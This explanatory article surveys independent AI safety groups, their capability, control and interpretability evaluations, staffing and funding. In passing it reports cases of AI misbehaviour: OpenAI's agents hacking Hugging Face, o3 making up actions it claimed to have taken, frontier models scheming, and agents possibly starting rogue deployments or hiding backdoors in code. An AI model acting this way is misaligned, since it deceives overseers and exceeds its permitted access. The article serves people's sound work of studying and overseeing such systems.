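# Independent AI Safety Research Groups and the Capability Evaluations They Publish

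## What independent safety groups do, and why outside testing exists

Independent AI safety research groups study the risks of advanced AI systems and are not part of a government or the companies that build those systems. Some are nonprofits and some are businesses. They write tests and run them on new models, attack the safeguards that companies place around their own AI agents, and examine the inner workings of models. The field is small, and a handful of specialised groups do most of the work that involves privileged access, alongside two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

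Frontier developers are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the current limit of capability. The cutoff is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to professionalize outside scrutiny, sets it at one year behind the best models on a broad set of benchmarks, so a company that stops improving its models can lose its frontier status. When a frontier developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which is its own report on its tests of the model and the safeguards it has added. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares the system card to a company's financial statements, with the difference that an established profession exists to check financial statements.

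### What a test can show

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, such as whether it could break into a bank's server. Whether it would try to without instructions is a question about its propensities. Capability is the natural place to start because a model that cannot do a dangerous thing is safe in that one respect, whatever its propensities.

It is harder to show that a model lacks a capability than to show that it has one. A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting its best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. A pass proves that the capability exists, but a fail may mean either that the model lacks it or that the testers gave up too early, so a low score is weak evidence unless we know how hard they tried. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 blog post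 by AI Lab Watch, therefore argues that outside testers should get somewhat deeper access than ordinary users will, such as a version of the model without safety filters, because their failure to find a dangerous capability is then better evidence that users will fail too.

Three subjects recur in the work of these groups.

Cyber evaluations measure how far a model could help a human attacker, or replace one. Testers typically build an isolated network with planted weaknesses, give the model a command line and a goal such as retrieving a hidden file, and count the successes. Cyber capabilities are unusually well suited to testing because a computer can check whether the break-in worked. Irregular, a security company, tested the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5 and published its own account in August 2025. Brundage and colleagues cite this as one of the cases in which an outside tester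 added public detail to the brief mention that a system card tends to give.

Control research studies whether AI agents working inside a company could do serious harm before anyone noticed and stopped them, on the pessimistic assumption that the agents' aims differ from those of the people who run them. METR, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, California, examined a version of this question at four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and told it how they monitored their agents. METR then assessed whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents could plausibly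 start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months. The conclusion is a judgement based on METR's own tests, company statements and published literature, rather than on a single score.

Interpretability researchers explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look in these for patterns that track something meaningful, such as whether the model is treating a conversation as a test. They can then suppress a pattern and see whether the behaviour changes. This requires access to the model's weights or activations (white-box access), which outsiders have rarely had for the leading closed models. In November 2026 OpenAI signed an agreement under which Goodfire, an interpretability company,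 will place researchers inside OpenAI to analyse the internals of its models and help monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the help but thought it looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He has a point, since the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some as the work proceeds.

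### Why outsiders do it

The developer knows its model best and has more staff and computing power than any outside group, so the case for outsiders is fairly weak on technical skill alone. One reader of the AI Lab Watch post recalled an employee of a leading company saying that external evaluators were very slow and that the company was far better at eliciting capabilities from its own models. That account is second-hand, but Brundage and colleagues, writing from the other side, also say that outside evaluators apply a fraction of the effort of the best internal teams, in testing windows that rarely exceed a few weeks and often last only days.

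The case for outside testing rests mostly on incentives. The company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also earns money by releasing it, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Someone who reads a reassuring system card cannot tell whether the company softened a bad result or left it out. Outside testers have less reason to do either, and those who work with several developers can also compare them and pass good safeguards from one to another. There is also some evidence that outside testing helps in practice. Tests by the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. However, these institutes have had better access than most private groups, so their record only partly supports the case for private testing.

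### From ARC Evals to METR

Outside testing of AI models is a recent practice. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, left in 2022 and set up an evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano. The team, called ARC Evals, worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test early versions of GPT-4 and Claude before their release. It published its first account of this work in March 2023.

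The team was looking for what Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) called "autonomous replication and adaptation" in its fuller report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*: the ability of an AI agent to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles in the outside world. They judged that systems with this ability could have wide-ranging consequences that are hard to foresee. They concluded that casual users who could not train the models further were highly unlikely to bring these versions of GPT-4 or Claude close to it. They also found that training developers did for unrelated purposes could raise the relevant abilities, and that performance depended a good deal on prompting and on scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and act step by step.

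OpenAI also acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had access to the released version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. It wrote that a reliable judgement would need experiments with both fine-tuning and the released version. The best-known early outside test was therefore of a somewhat weaker model than the one the public received.

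ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave its parent, ARC. On 4 December it became a standalone nonprofit under its present name, METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

In 2024, AI Lab Watch reported that METR had no standing arrangements to test new models before release, though many people in AI safety assumed it did. By its account, METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and had received no special access since. The only recent case of a developer sharing a model with a named evaluator before release was Google DeepMind's with the British institute, and DeepMind shared only a model with its safety training in place and did not allow fine-tuning. METR's own list of evaluation reports fits this account, with no entries between March 2023 and a report on GPT-4o in August 2024. METR has since published eleven reports on work done in partnership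 with developers. In autumn 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four outside groups.

The move inside the companies gives outside groups earlier access to models, which until recently they often saw only in final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argued that testing at that stage could not have caught that year's incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. In Apollo's view, some of the gravest risks come from models that a company is using internally long before anyone outside has heard of them.

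### Researcher, evaluator, auditor

Newspapers, companies and sometimes the groups' own supporters use "evaluator" and "auditor" interchangeably. METR tried to correct this in a post of 30 May 2024, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, in which Barnes wrote that METR "has not intended to claim to have audited anything". She explained that its work on GPT-4 and Claude was a set of informal pilots or research collaborations, all covered by confidentiality agreements. METR had no right or responsibility to report its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally committed to considering those findings in release decisions. METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, let alone an audit. The confusion was understandable, since the ARC Evals website had once floated the idea of certifying companies that met voluntary safety standards.

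Each role gives readers grounds to believe different things. A researcher picks a question, often about how to measure something, and publishes an answer that is only as reliable as its method. Researchers do not need a developer's agreement to test public models. For example, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

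An evaluator applies a measurement to a particular model and reports the result. This is more systematic than red-teaming, in which experts in fields such as biology probe a model without a fixed script. AI Lab Watch contrasted roughly ten hours of open-ended probing per expert with about ten thousand hours to build a suite of standardised tests. An evaluator can do the job well without having an opinion on whether the developer is behaving responsibly.

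Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, meant to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets some standard. An auditor therefore has to look for what the company has failed to mention, which a capability test does not attempt. Saying that "METR tested the model before release" gives no such assurance, and a developer that lets readers think it does is taking credit for scrutiny it has not undergone.

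A single organisation may do all of this work. Within two months in autumn 2026, METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, a review of part of Anthropic's own risk report, and the study of public models. The reviews come closest to auditing. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and count an earlier review, from October 2025, among the first audits at the lowest level. METR wrote that its four-company pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and pointed out that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information.

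### Why a result may stay unpublished

Developers run many more tests than they describe, and outside groups learn things that they never print. Some of the reasons are good ones.

The clearest reason to withhold details is that they can be dangerous. If a report explains how a model broke into a piece of software, attackers can use the same method, at least until someone fixes the flaw. Developers already withhold details of how they think a model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it is hard to object to that. But the danger is usually in the method, and a developer can often share the conclusion and some idea of its severity without revealing the method.

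A more ordinary concern is keeping unreleased models secret. AI Lab Watch, which was pressing companies to share more, conceded that giving access before release makes leaks more likely. Leaks could reveal release dates, product features, capabilities, and demonstrations of the model misbehaving. Any company developing a product would normally keep most of this confidential, but the public would want to know about the misbehavior.

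Commercial sensitivity can also be either a legitimate or a self-serving reason to withhold information. Anthropic gives misuse and commercial sensitivity as its two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work, and cites information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. That reason is legitimate, since a rival could learn a lot from such figures. But a bad test result is commercially sensitive too, because it may reduce sales. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes it, allows OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

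Sometimes a developer has no result fit to publish. It may never have run the test, or may have run it in a hurry without the specialists to interpret it. Outside help also takes work from the developer. Anthropic said its early work with METR required significant science and engineering support from the company. Brundage and colleagues also mention technical problems, such as software faults that appear only after hours of running and updates that change the model halfway through an evaluation. Withholding a number from a botched run arguably helps readers, because they can't tell a low score caused by poor elicitation from one that is truly reassuring.

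Developers have no general duty to publish evaluation results. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now partly fill this gap, but outside evaluations have mostly taken place under private contracts whose terms few people see, and a developer can leave out a result it has no strong reason to publish. Brundage and colleagues accept that information hazards justify some omissions, but argue that they fall far short of explaining the gaps in current reporting. Several of them work for organisations that would gain from more outside scrutiny, but it is hard to see how a developer could rebut their claim without showing someone independent what it had left out.

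The lack of a duty also affects the evaluators, because a group that depends on voluntary access has to stay on good terms with the companies that grant it. METR acknowledged this in 2026. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

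## Who the groups are and how they choose a subject

### How many people do this work

Estimates of the size of AI safety research depend heavily on who is counted. The most detailed public list is in the online post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which counts 67 active organisations doing technical safety research, with the equivalent of 604 full-time staff. Another 49 organisations with about 500 staff worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Its author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022, so on these figures the field nearly tripled in three years.

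A minority of the 604 work on the subjects covered here. Adding up the post's table by subject gives 122 people in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, 21 in AI security and 11 in control. These totals include people outside the independent groups, such as 40 of the interpretability researchers, who work at Anthropic, and 50 of the evaluators, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute. The other 50 evaluators work at METR and Apollo Research, the only independent organisations listed under evaluations. The figure for control is probably too low, because the table counts each organisation under a single subject. All of METR's staff count as evaluators, for example, although METR also does control research.

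The author searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, and then visited their websites to estimate how many people worked there. This works best for groups that call themselves AI safety organisations. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, objected that many academics do safety research without that label and that many Chinese groups were missing. The researcher also said the Center had about 18 technical safety staff, while the post lists 10. The list also omits Irregular, the company that tested GPT-5's cyber capabilities.

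The biggest uncertainty is probably how many people at the developers to count. The post counts 85 technical safety staff across Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at companies, work on "iterative alignment", the routine work of training models to behave as intended. Including them would nearly double the overall total, though it is debatable whether their work is safety research or product development.

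A better count may become available. In spring 2026 MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, paid a contractor to estimate the headcount and yearly spending of every organisation in the field. MATS was expected to publish the results later that year, but no report seems to have appeared by early December. In *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), the contractor described some of the difficulties. Funders often take advisory roles at the groups they support, so one man was listed at four organisations. Contractors can be left out of the count, as this one was. Some organisations work on AI only part of the time. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers on a range of global problems, spends perhaps 10 to 25 percent of its effort on AI. Many other groups were little more than a website someone had made in a weekend.

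### The main groups

A group's recent staff page is a better guide to its size than a survey. The table below gives the number of names that METR and FAR.AI listed in November 2026 (FAR.AI's are on its page *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*) and that Apollo Research listed in July. The Transluce figure comes from *Transluce*, a profile on the jobs site Built In, and the remaining staff figures come from the 2025 field count.

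| Group | Founded | Legal form | Staff | Subject | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research | by 2024 | Nonprofit | 6 (2025) | Cyber | Tests of simple AI agents on hacking exercises |
| Irregular | 2023 | Company | Not in the 2025 count | Cyber | Its own account of testing GPT-5 |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Nonprofit | 10 (2025) | Control | Investigation, with METR, of how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face |
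| METR | 2023 | Nonprofit | At least 32 | Capabilities and control | Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
| Transluce | 2024 | Nonprofit | 20 | Interpretability and oversight tools | Docent, software for analysing what AI agents did |
| Goodfire | 2024 | Public benefit corporation | 29 (2025) | Interpretability | Methods for studying the internals of very large models |
| Timaeus | 2023 | Nonprofit | 8 (2025) | Interpretability | Studies of how structure forms in a network during training |
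| Apollo Research | 2023 | Public benefit corporation since 2026 | 37 | Scheming, monitoring and governance | Early evidence that frontier models can scheme |
| FAR.AI | 2022 | Nonprofit | 51 | Several technical subjects, plus events | Study of whether training with lie detectors makes models honest or evasive |

Some of these groups have grown quickly. Apollo had 19 staff in the 2025 count and FAR.AI had 15. Only about half of FAR.AI's current staff are technical, and many of the others run events and training programmes.

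The groups are still very small for the work they take on. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist carried out the outside investigation, according to Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*. Money does not seem to be the main limit. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, a lot for an organisation that had about ten staff the year before.

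Several newer groups are even smaller. Luthien, an AI control group founded in 2024, had one full-time employee in the 2025 count and builds products for companies that use AI coding agents. Geodesic, founded in 2025, had four full-time employees and works on monitoring chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons. Gray Swan AI, which works on AI security, had three.

### What each subject demands

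MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that safety organisations most lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. This shortage makes them extremely selective in hiring, and MATS found that AI automation was raising hiring standards further. A new group should therefore probably choose a subject its founders know well enough to teach before asking whether it can get the computing power and access.

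Control is perhaps the easiest subject to start on without special access. In the field's founding study, Redwood used GPT-4 as a stand-in for a deceptive model and tested ways to detect backdoors it might hide in code. A small team can run similar experiments on any public model that can program well enough. The work suits people who can run many quick experiments and think clearly about what a hostile AI would try. In *Redwood Research*, a notice for trainees, MATS asks for "fast empirical iterators and strategists".

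A stand-in monitoring system may work quite differently from a company's real one, which the company knows far better than any outsider. Arb Research names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK institute among those already working on control. A small group probably adds most by inventing methods that these larger teams can adopt or, with a company's cooperation, by attacking a monitoring system that its builders are inclined to trust.

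Cyber evaluations need security expertise at least as much as AI expertise. Apollo Research, which is hiring for both monitoring and security, does not require a formal background in AI safety for any of its open roles. A small team can rent a public model and give it a standard hacking exercise, so even a group the size of Palisade can contribute. However, such a group faces strong competition from governments. UK AISI, for example, publishes on cyber capabilities, control, red-teaming and model transparency. An outside team that runs similar tests on the same models, later and with less access, can at best check UK AISI's results.

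Interpretability researchers need a model's activations, which rules out most closed models. They can get activations from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Transluce planned to apply its tools to such models first, so that others could vet its analyses, and then to work with frontier companies. It has since used AI "investigator" agents to find odd behaviours in open-weight models, including a tendency to recommend self-harm to users. Transluce also tested OpenAI's o3 before release, which didn't require white-box access, and found that the model made up actions it had supposedly taken.

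The computing cost depends on the size of the model. The 2025 field count includes two interpretability groups with two people each, and a team that size can do serious work on small models. It would struggle even to set up the collection of activations from a model with a trillion parameters, which Goodfire covered in an engineering article in February 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own interpretability teams, with direct access to their frontier models.

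The experience of Google DeepMind's team also shows the risk of building a group around one technique. In 2025 the team published negative results for sparse autoencoders, a popular method of breaking activations into parts that people can interpret, and made that research a lower priority. A team inside a large company can absorb such a change fairly easily, but a small group that has raised money and hired people for a single method might not survive it.

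Outside testing adds more for some developers than for others. *Ecosystem Research notes* says that DeepSeek and xAI "basically don't have safety teams", and Arb Research found that Chinese companies often make little attempt at safety and release a model's weights as soon as they finish training it. These judgements rest on public information and may miss work inside the companies, and Arb Research itself lists two safety teams at xAI. If the judgements are even roughly right, a new group without connections could do some of its most useful work on Chinese open-weight models, which it can test without asking anyone. METR's partners so far have been OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, several of which already test their models extensively.

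Groups can also change subject. METR's *Member of Technical Staff*, a job advertisement from about March 2026, listed capabilities among four main research streams but marked it "currently paused". METR published capability results that autumn, so the pause was partial or short. Its own profile now puts more weight on whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them.

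Apollo Research specialises in scheming, which is when an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. It became known for testing models for this, but in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) it made evaluations its second priority, behind research into how scheming arises. It argued that tests of current models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo now studies trends in training, such as whether reinforcement learning on longer tasks makes models more deceptive. It still runs evaluations, mainly to distinguish patterns that recur across many models from the quirks of one.

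Apollo's argument is strong for a group that wants its findings to last, since a test result goes out of date when the next model arrives. It is a weaker reason for everyone to stop testing, because somebody has to examine each new model. If the established groups do less of that, newcomers have more to do.

### Nonprofit, company or something between

A group's choice of subject affects its legal form, because only some kinds of safety work have paying customers. A company that runs AI coding agents may pay for software to monitor them, but few customers will pay for a critical report on someone else's model.

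METR, Redwood, FAR.AI and Transluce are nonprofits, which have no shareholders and can rely on donations. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside the shareholders' interests. The table also lists Apollo as a public benefit corporation, but it still gets part of its money from philanthropy, as a nonprofit can.

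When Apollo Research launched in 2023, it had not decided whether to be a nonprofit or a company with a public purpose. It began under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that gives a project a legal home, and left in January 2026 to become a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its research and evaluations was growing fast and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It raised money from investors to build a separate product arm, which now sells Watcher, a tool that blocks or records undesirable actions by coding agents. Philanthropy still pays for part of its governance work and research.

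Apollo also tried to protect its mission from commercial pressure. It reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his AI forecasts, was the first to take the seat. Apollo will add a second such seat if the board grows to six. A reserved seat protects the mission better than a promise would, but the two ordinary directors can outvote the mission director, so the protection depends heavily on who they are and on the further safeguards that Apollo said it was still working on.

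Luthien gave more practical reasons for the same change. It had joined a startup programme that accepts only for-profit companies, grants were arriving too slowly for a fast-moving market, and it was still waiting for the US tax authorities to rule on whether donors could deduct their gifts. These delays can matter more to a one-person group than general arguments about incentives.

When a nonprofit becomes a company, its donors may reasonably ask what happens to the work they paid for. Apollo bought its intellectual property from the old nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Earlier, in 2023, the alignment research nonprofit Ought sold its intellectual property to a new company, Elicit, and moved most of its staff there. The *Ecosystem Research notes* compare this to OpenAI's conversion and raise the question of how Ought's donors felt about it. Austin Chen, a friend of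 Elicit's founders, replied that Ought had spent roughly $10 million in total and got back about $8 million by selling its shares in Elicit, money it can now spend on other charitable projects.

Transluce has remained a nonprofit, but about a fifth of its funding in late 2025 came from earned revenue, which it hoped to turn into a sustainable business. It wanted donations to subsidise public-interest work that customers would not pay for. This lets it avoid becoming a for-profit company, but it has to satisfy both donors and customers.

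A commercial group can also sell itself to a company it studies. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic. OpenAI and Goodfire have so far announced only the research agreement of November 2026, but a purchase would have made one of the largest independent interpretability groups part of a developer. A nonprofit can also lose its people and research, as Ought did, but it has no shareholders who could sell it.

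### Where the staff come from

Many people in these groups used to work for the developers, as Barnes did. Neil Chowdhury worked on safety at OpenAI before joining the founding team of Transluce, according to MATS's *Neil Chowdhury*. Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* mentions staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of them is Nick Cammarata, formerly of OpenAI. His research particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive during the talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Others come from government. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, previously led the US government's AI testing centre.

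Former employees of AI developers know how those companies work, which helps outside groups ask better questions. But the groups have to compete with developers for the same people. A METR job advertisement offered researchers between about $286,000 and $503,000 a year.

Staff also move between independent groups. Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, described himself as Redwood's chief scientist in June 2026. By November, METR listed him among its technical staff.

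Some people in AI safety think evaluation groups, and METR in particular, have taken too many people away from other safety work. In an online exchange, Barnes replied that only two or three of METR's employees had been working full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. She said she kept track of this when hiring because she did not want to pull people away from other good work.

One critic went through METR's staff page and recognised about half the names as people who had been involved in AI safety for four to eight years. They included Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on AI at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy since at least 2018, and several people who had held research fellowships or done doctorates at safety-minded institutes. The critic thought most of them would have found another related project if METR had not hired them.

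Barnes accepted that she had overstated her claim in an earlier wording, but she defended its substance. Going through the names, she pointed out that some had joined straight from university, some had worked on grants or policy, and several had never held a full-time safety job. By contrast, she named from memory about thirty people at Anthropic who had done technical safety work for several years before joining, nine of whom had come from universities or nonprofits. Another participant agreed that Anthropic had done a great deal of harm to the supply of technical researchers and that METR had done no significant harm.

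The disagreement was partly about which skills are scarce. The critics were less concerned about technical researchers than about people who can found organisations, manage them and explain the risks to others. One critic wrote that METR and Apollo had drawn the most talented people after the AI companies. Many had gone there to work on policies under which developers promise stronger safeguards once their models reach certain capabilities, which this critic thought had failed. METR is more positive in its own profile, noting that many developers have adopted policies built on its idea. Barnes replied to the critics that the UK institute was much larger than either group and that the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably employed more generalists than METR did.

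Barnes has the stronger argument about technical researchers, at least for the period she was describing. But her comparison with Anthropic is less reassuring than it sounds, because losing even one senior researcher would hurt a nonprofit with ten employees. Redwood lost one when Greenblatt joined METR, unless he now works for both organisations. His move may do little harm to control research, since METR and Redwood already do much of it together, but he is the kind of experienced supervisor that the groups MATS interviewed could not find enough of.

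## Paying for the work and staying independent

The groups compete with developers for staff, so they need a lot of money. In an earlier fundraising appeal in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that fundraising partly limits how many people METR can hire. Developers could easily pay for all of this work, but the testers would then depend on the companies they were testing. Most groups seek other funding first, although every source of money creates some dependence.

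### Foundations, pooled funds and individual donors

Foundations provide most of the larger sums. They can commit money for several years and let a group spend it as it likes, so the group can hire people and publish work that no customer would buy. But very few foundations fund this field on a large scale. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, Coefficient Giving is widely considered the world's largest funder of AI safety work.

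Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, is unusually open about how much it relies on one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Its *Funders* page lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million in October 2026, by far its largest grant to Epoch, bringing its total since 2022 to about $47.8 million. The other donors with published amounts gave about $2.2 million in total, so roughly 96% of the itemised money came from Coefficient Giving. Its share of Epoch's total income is somewhat lower, because the list omits small gifts, the size of a grant from Schmidt Sciences, and fees.

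One funder probably supplied nearly all of the more than $30 million committed to FAR.AI in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) thanks "a diverse group of leading organizations" and names five principal supporters, but doesn't say how much each gave. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces the text of a grant of $28,675,000 over three years, which Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended in September 2025. It seems likely that FAR.AI counted that grant in full. The grant comes to less than $10 million a year, which is a more useful figure for judging what FAR.AI can spend.

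Both groups would have to shrink drastically if Coefficient Giving stopped funding them, and their managers presumably know it, though none of this shows that the foundation has interfered with anyone's findings. Coefficient Giving declined a $1 million request from Coordinal Research, a small safety organisation. In *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter essay from mid-2026, Coordinal's founder described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving also recruits founders to start organisations it thinks the field lacks, through a programme called Project Tailwind. This may well fill real gaps, but it increases the foundation's influence over which groups exist.

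Pooled funds combine money from several donors, which dilutes the influence of each. METR's first large grant came this way. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the nonprofit TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* puts the group's share at about $17 million. The initiative's backers include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, and its other projects that year included school meals and forensic anthropology, so the money came from well outside AI safety. But the Audacious Project chooses a new set of grantees each year, and a group cannot plan on being chosen again.

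METR has since raised far more, with its *Updates* recording about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Paying all 32 of its listed staff the midpoint of its advertised salary range for researchers would cost about $13 million a year. Even with computing and other costs, the commitments probably cover several years or a much larger organisation. METR names more than a dozen supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Its funding is probably less concentrated than Epoch's, but the list of supporters can't confirm this because it gives no amounts.

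Individual donors can act quickly and take risks on small projects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, gave Epoch $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave Epoch $600,000. But people with enough money and interest to fund AI safety research often have money in AI companies too. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million Series A, an early investment round, in 2021.

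Such donors may soon matter much more. Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Stan concluded that funding for outside scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' market value. A slump in AI shares would cut evaluators' budgets just when developers were under most pressure to save money on safety.

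### Governments, industry and investors

A government client has no model to sell and may be able to act on what it learns. METR has received funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. But the client usually decides what the contract covers and may want the findings kept private. Epoch prefers work it can publish but makes exceptions when advising governments on sensitive topics. Public and private money are also sometimes combined. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that the US National Science Foundation ran its $10.9 million AI safety programme with Open Philanthropy.

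Some funds get their money from the AI industry, but no single company chooses their grantees. The main example is the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The fund is one of FAR.AI's principal supporters. Researchers with such grants do not need to please a particular company to get another, although the industry as a whole can decide how much money is available.

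Investors suit groups with something to sell, such as Apollo's monitoring software. They expect a return, so they may push a group towards products and away from public research. An investor can also be a competitor of the group's client. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, noted that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, more than a year before Goodfire became an embedded assessor at OpenAI. A Goodfire shareholder might therefore benefit if OpenAI's models looked bad, whereas the usual worry is that a tester will make its client's models look good. Public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still holds its stake or has any control over Goodfire.

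The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has published minimum conditions for independence, called AEF-1. They would require Goodfire to disclose a stake like Anthropic's but would not rule out the assessment. In a stricter precedent from medicine, two American heart associations let a panel member with ties to a competing drug company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

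### Fees from developers

Fees are the simplest way to pay for testing, and they create the most obvious conflict of interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and ignored signs of fraud.

Epoch accepts some paid work from developers. Its published list includes model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, a small pilot for Anthropic, and work with OpenAI to develop FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors do not subsidise its clients, and it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before accepting a project. The list doesn't include payment amounts, so readers cannot tell how much Epoch depends on this work. Epoch also invests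 part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that they would gain value when its work mattered most. This gives it a modest financial interest in the industry's success, which it openly states.

A much larger arrangement followed in September 2026, when Anthropic appointed the consulting firm Accenture to test its newest models and safeguards from inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly. It said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

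A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too big to depend on the fees. But it has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, of any Anthropic customer, so it seems unlikely to fully meet the requirement of operational independence.

### Why one year's revenue can mislead

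*Who Funds the Watchdogs* opens by using Redwood Research to show how fragile philanthropic funding can be. The group's revenue fell from about $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Both figures are correct. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* show the following amounts, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
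| 2021 | 13.9 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| 2022 | 12.0 | 12.8 | 10.9 |
| 2023 | 10.0 | 12.6 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 0.02 | 2.9 | 6.5 |

American nonprofits generally record an unconditional grant as revenue when the funder commits to it, even if the money is meant to last for years. Open Philanthropy recommended $10.7 million for Redwood to cover 18 months. If Redwood recorded all of that in the year of the commitment, its accounts would show a large surplus and then a deficit, even if its research continued unchanged. Redwood's imbalance in 2021 was the opposite of its imbalance in 2024. It took in six times what it spent, but this doesn't mean it had more money than it could use.

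Redwood's assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in one year, not the two years given in the essay. Much of the fall came from settling about $3.6 million in liabilities, so net assets fell by only $1.8 million. At the end of 2024, Redwood could still cover more than two years of spending at that year's rate.

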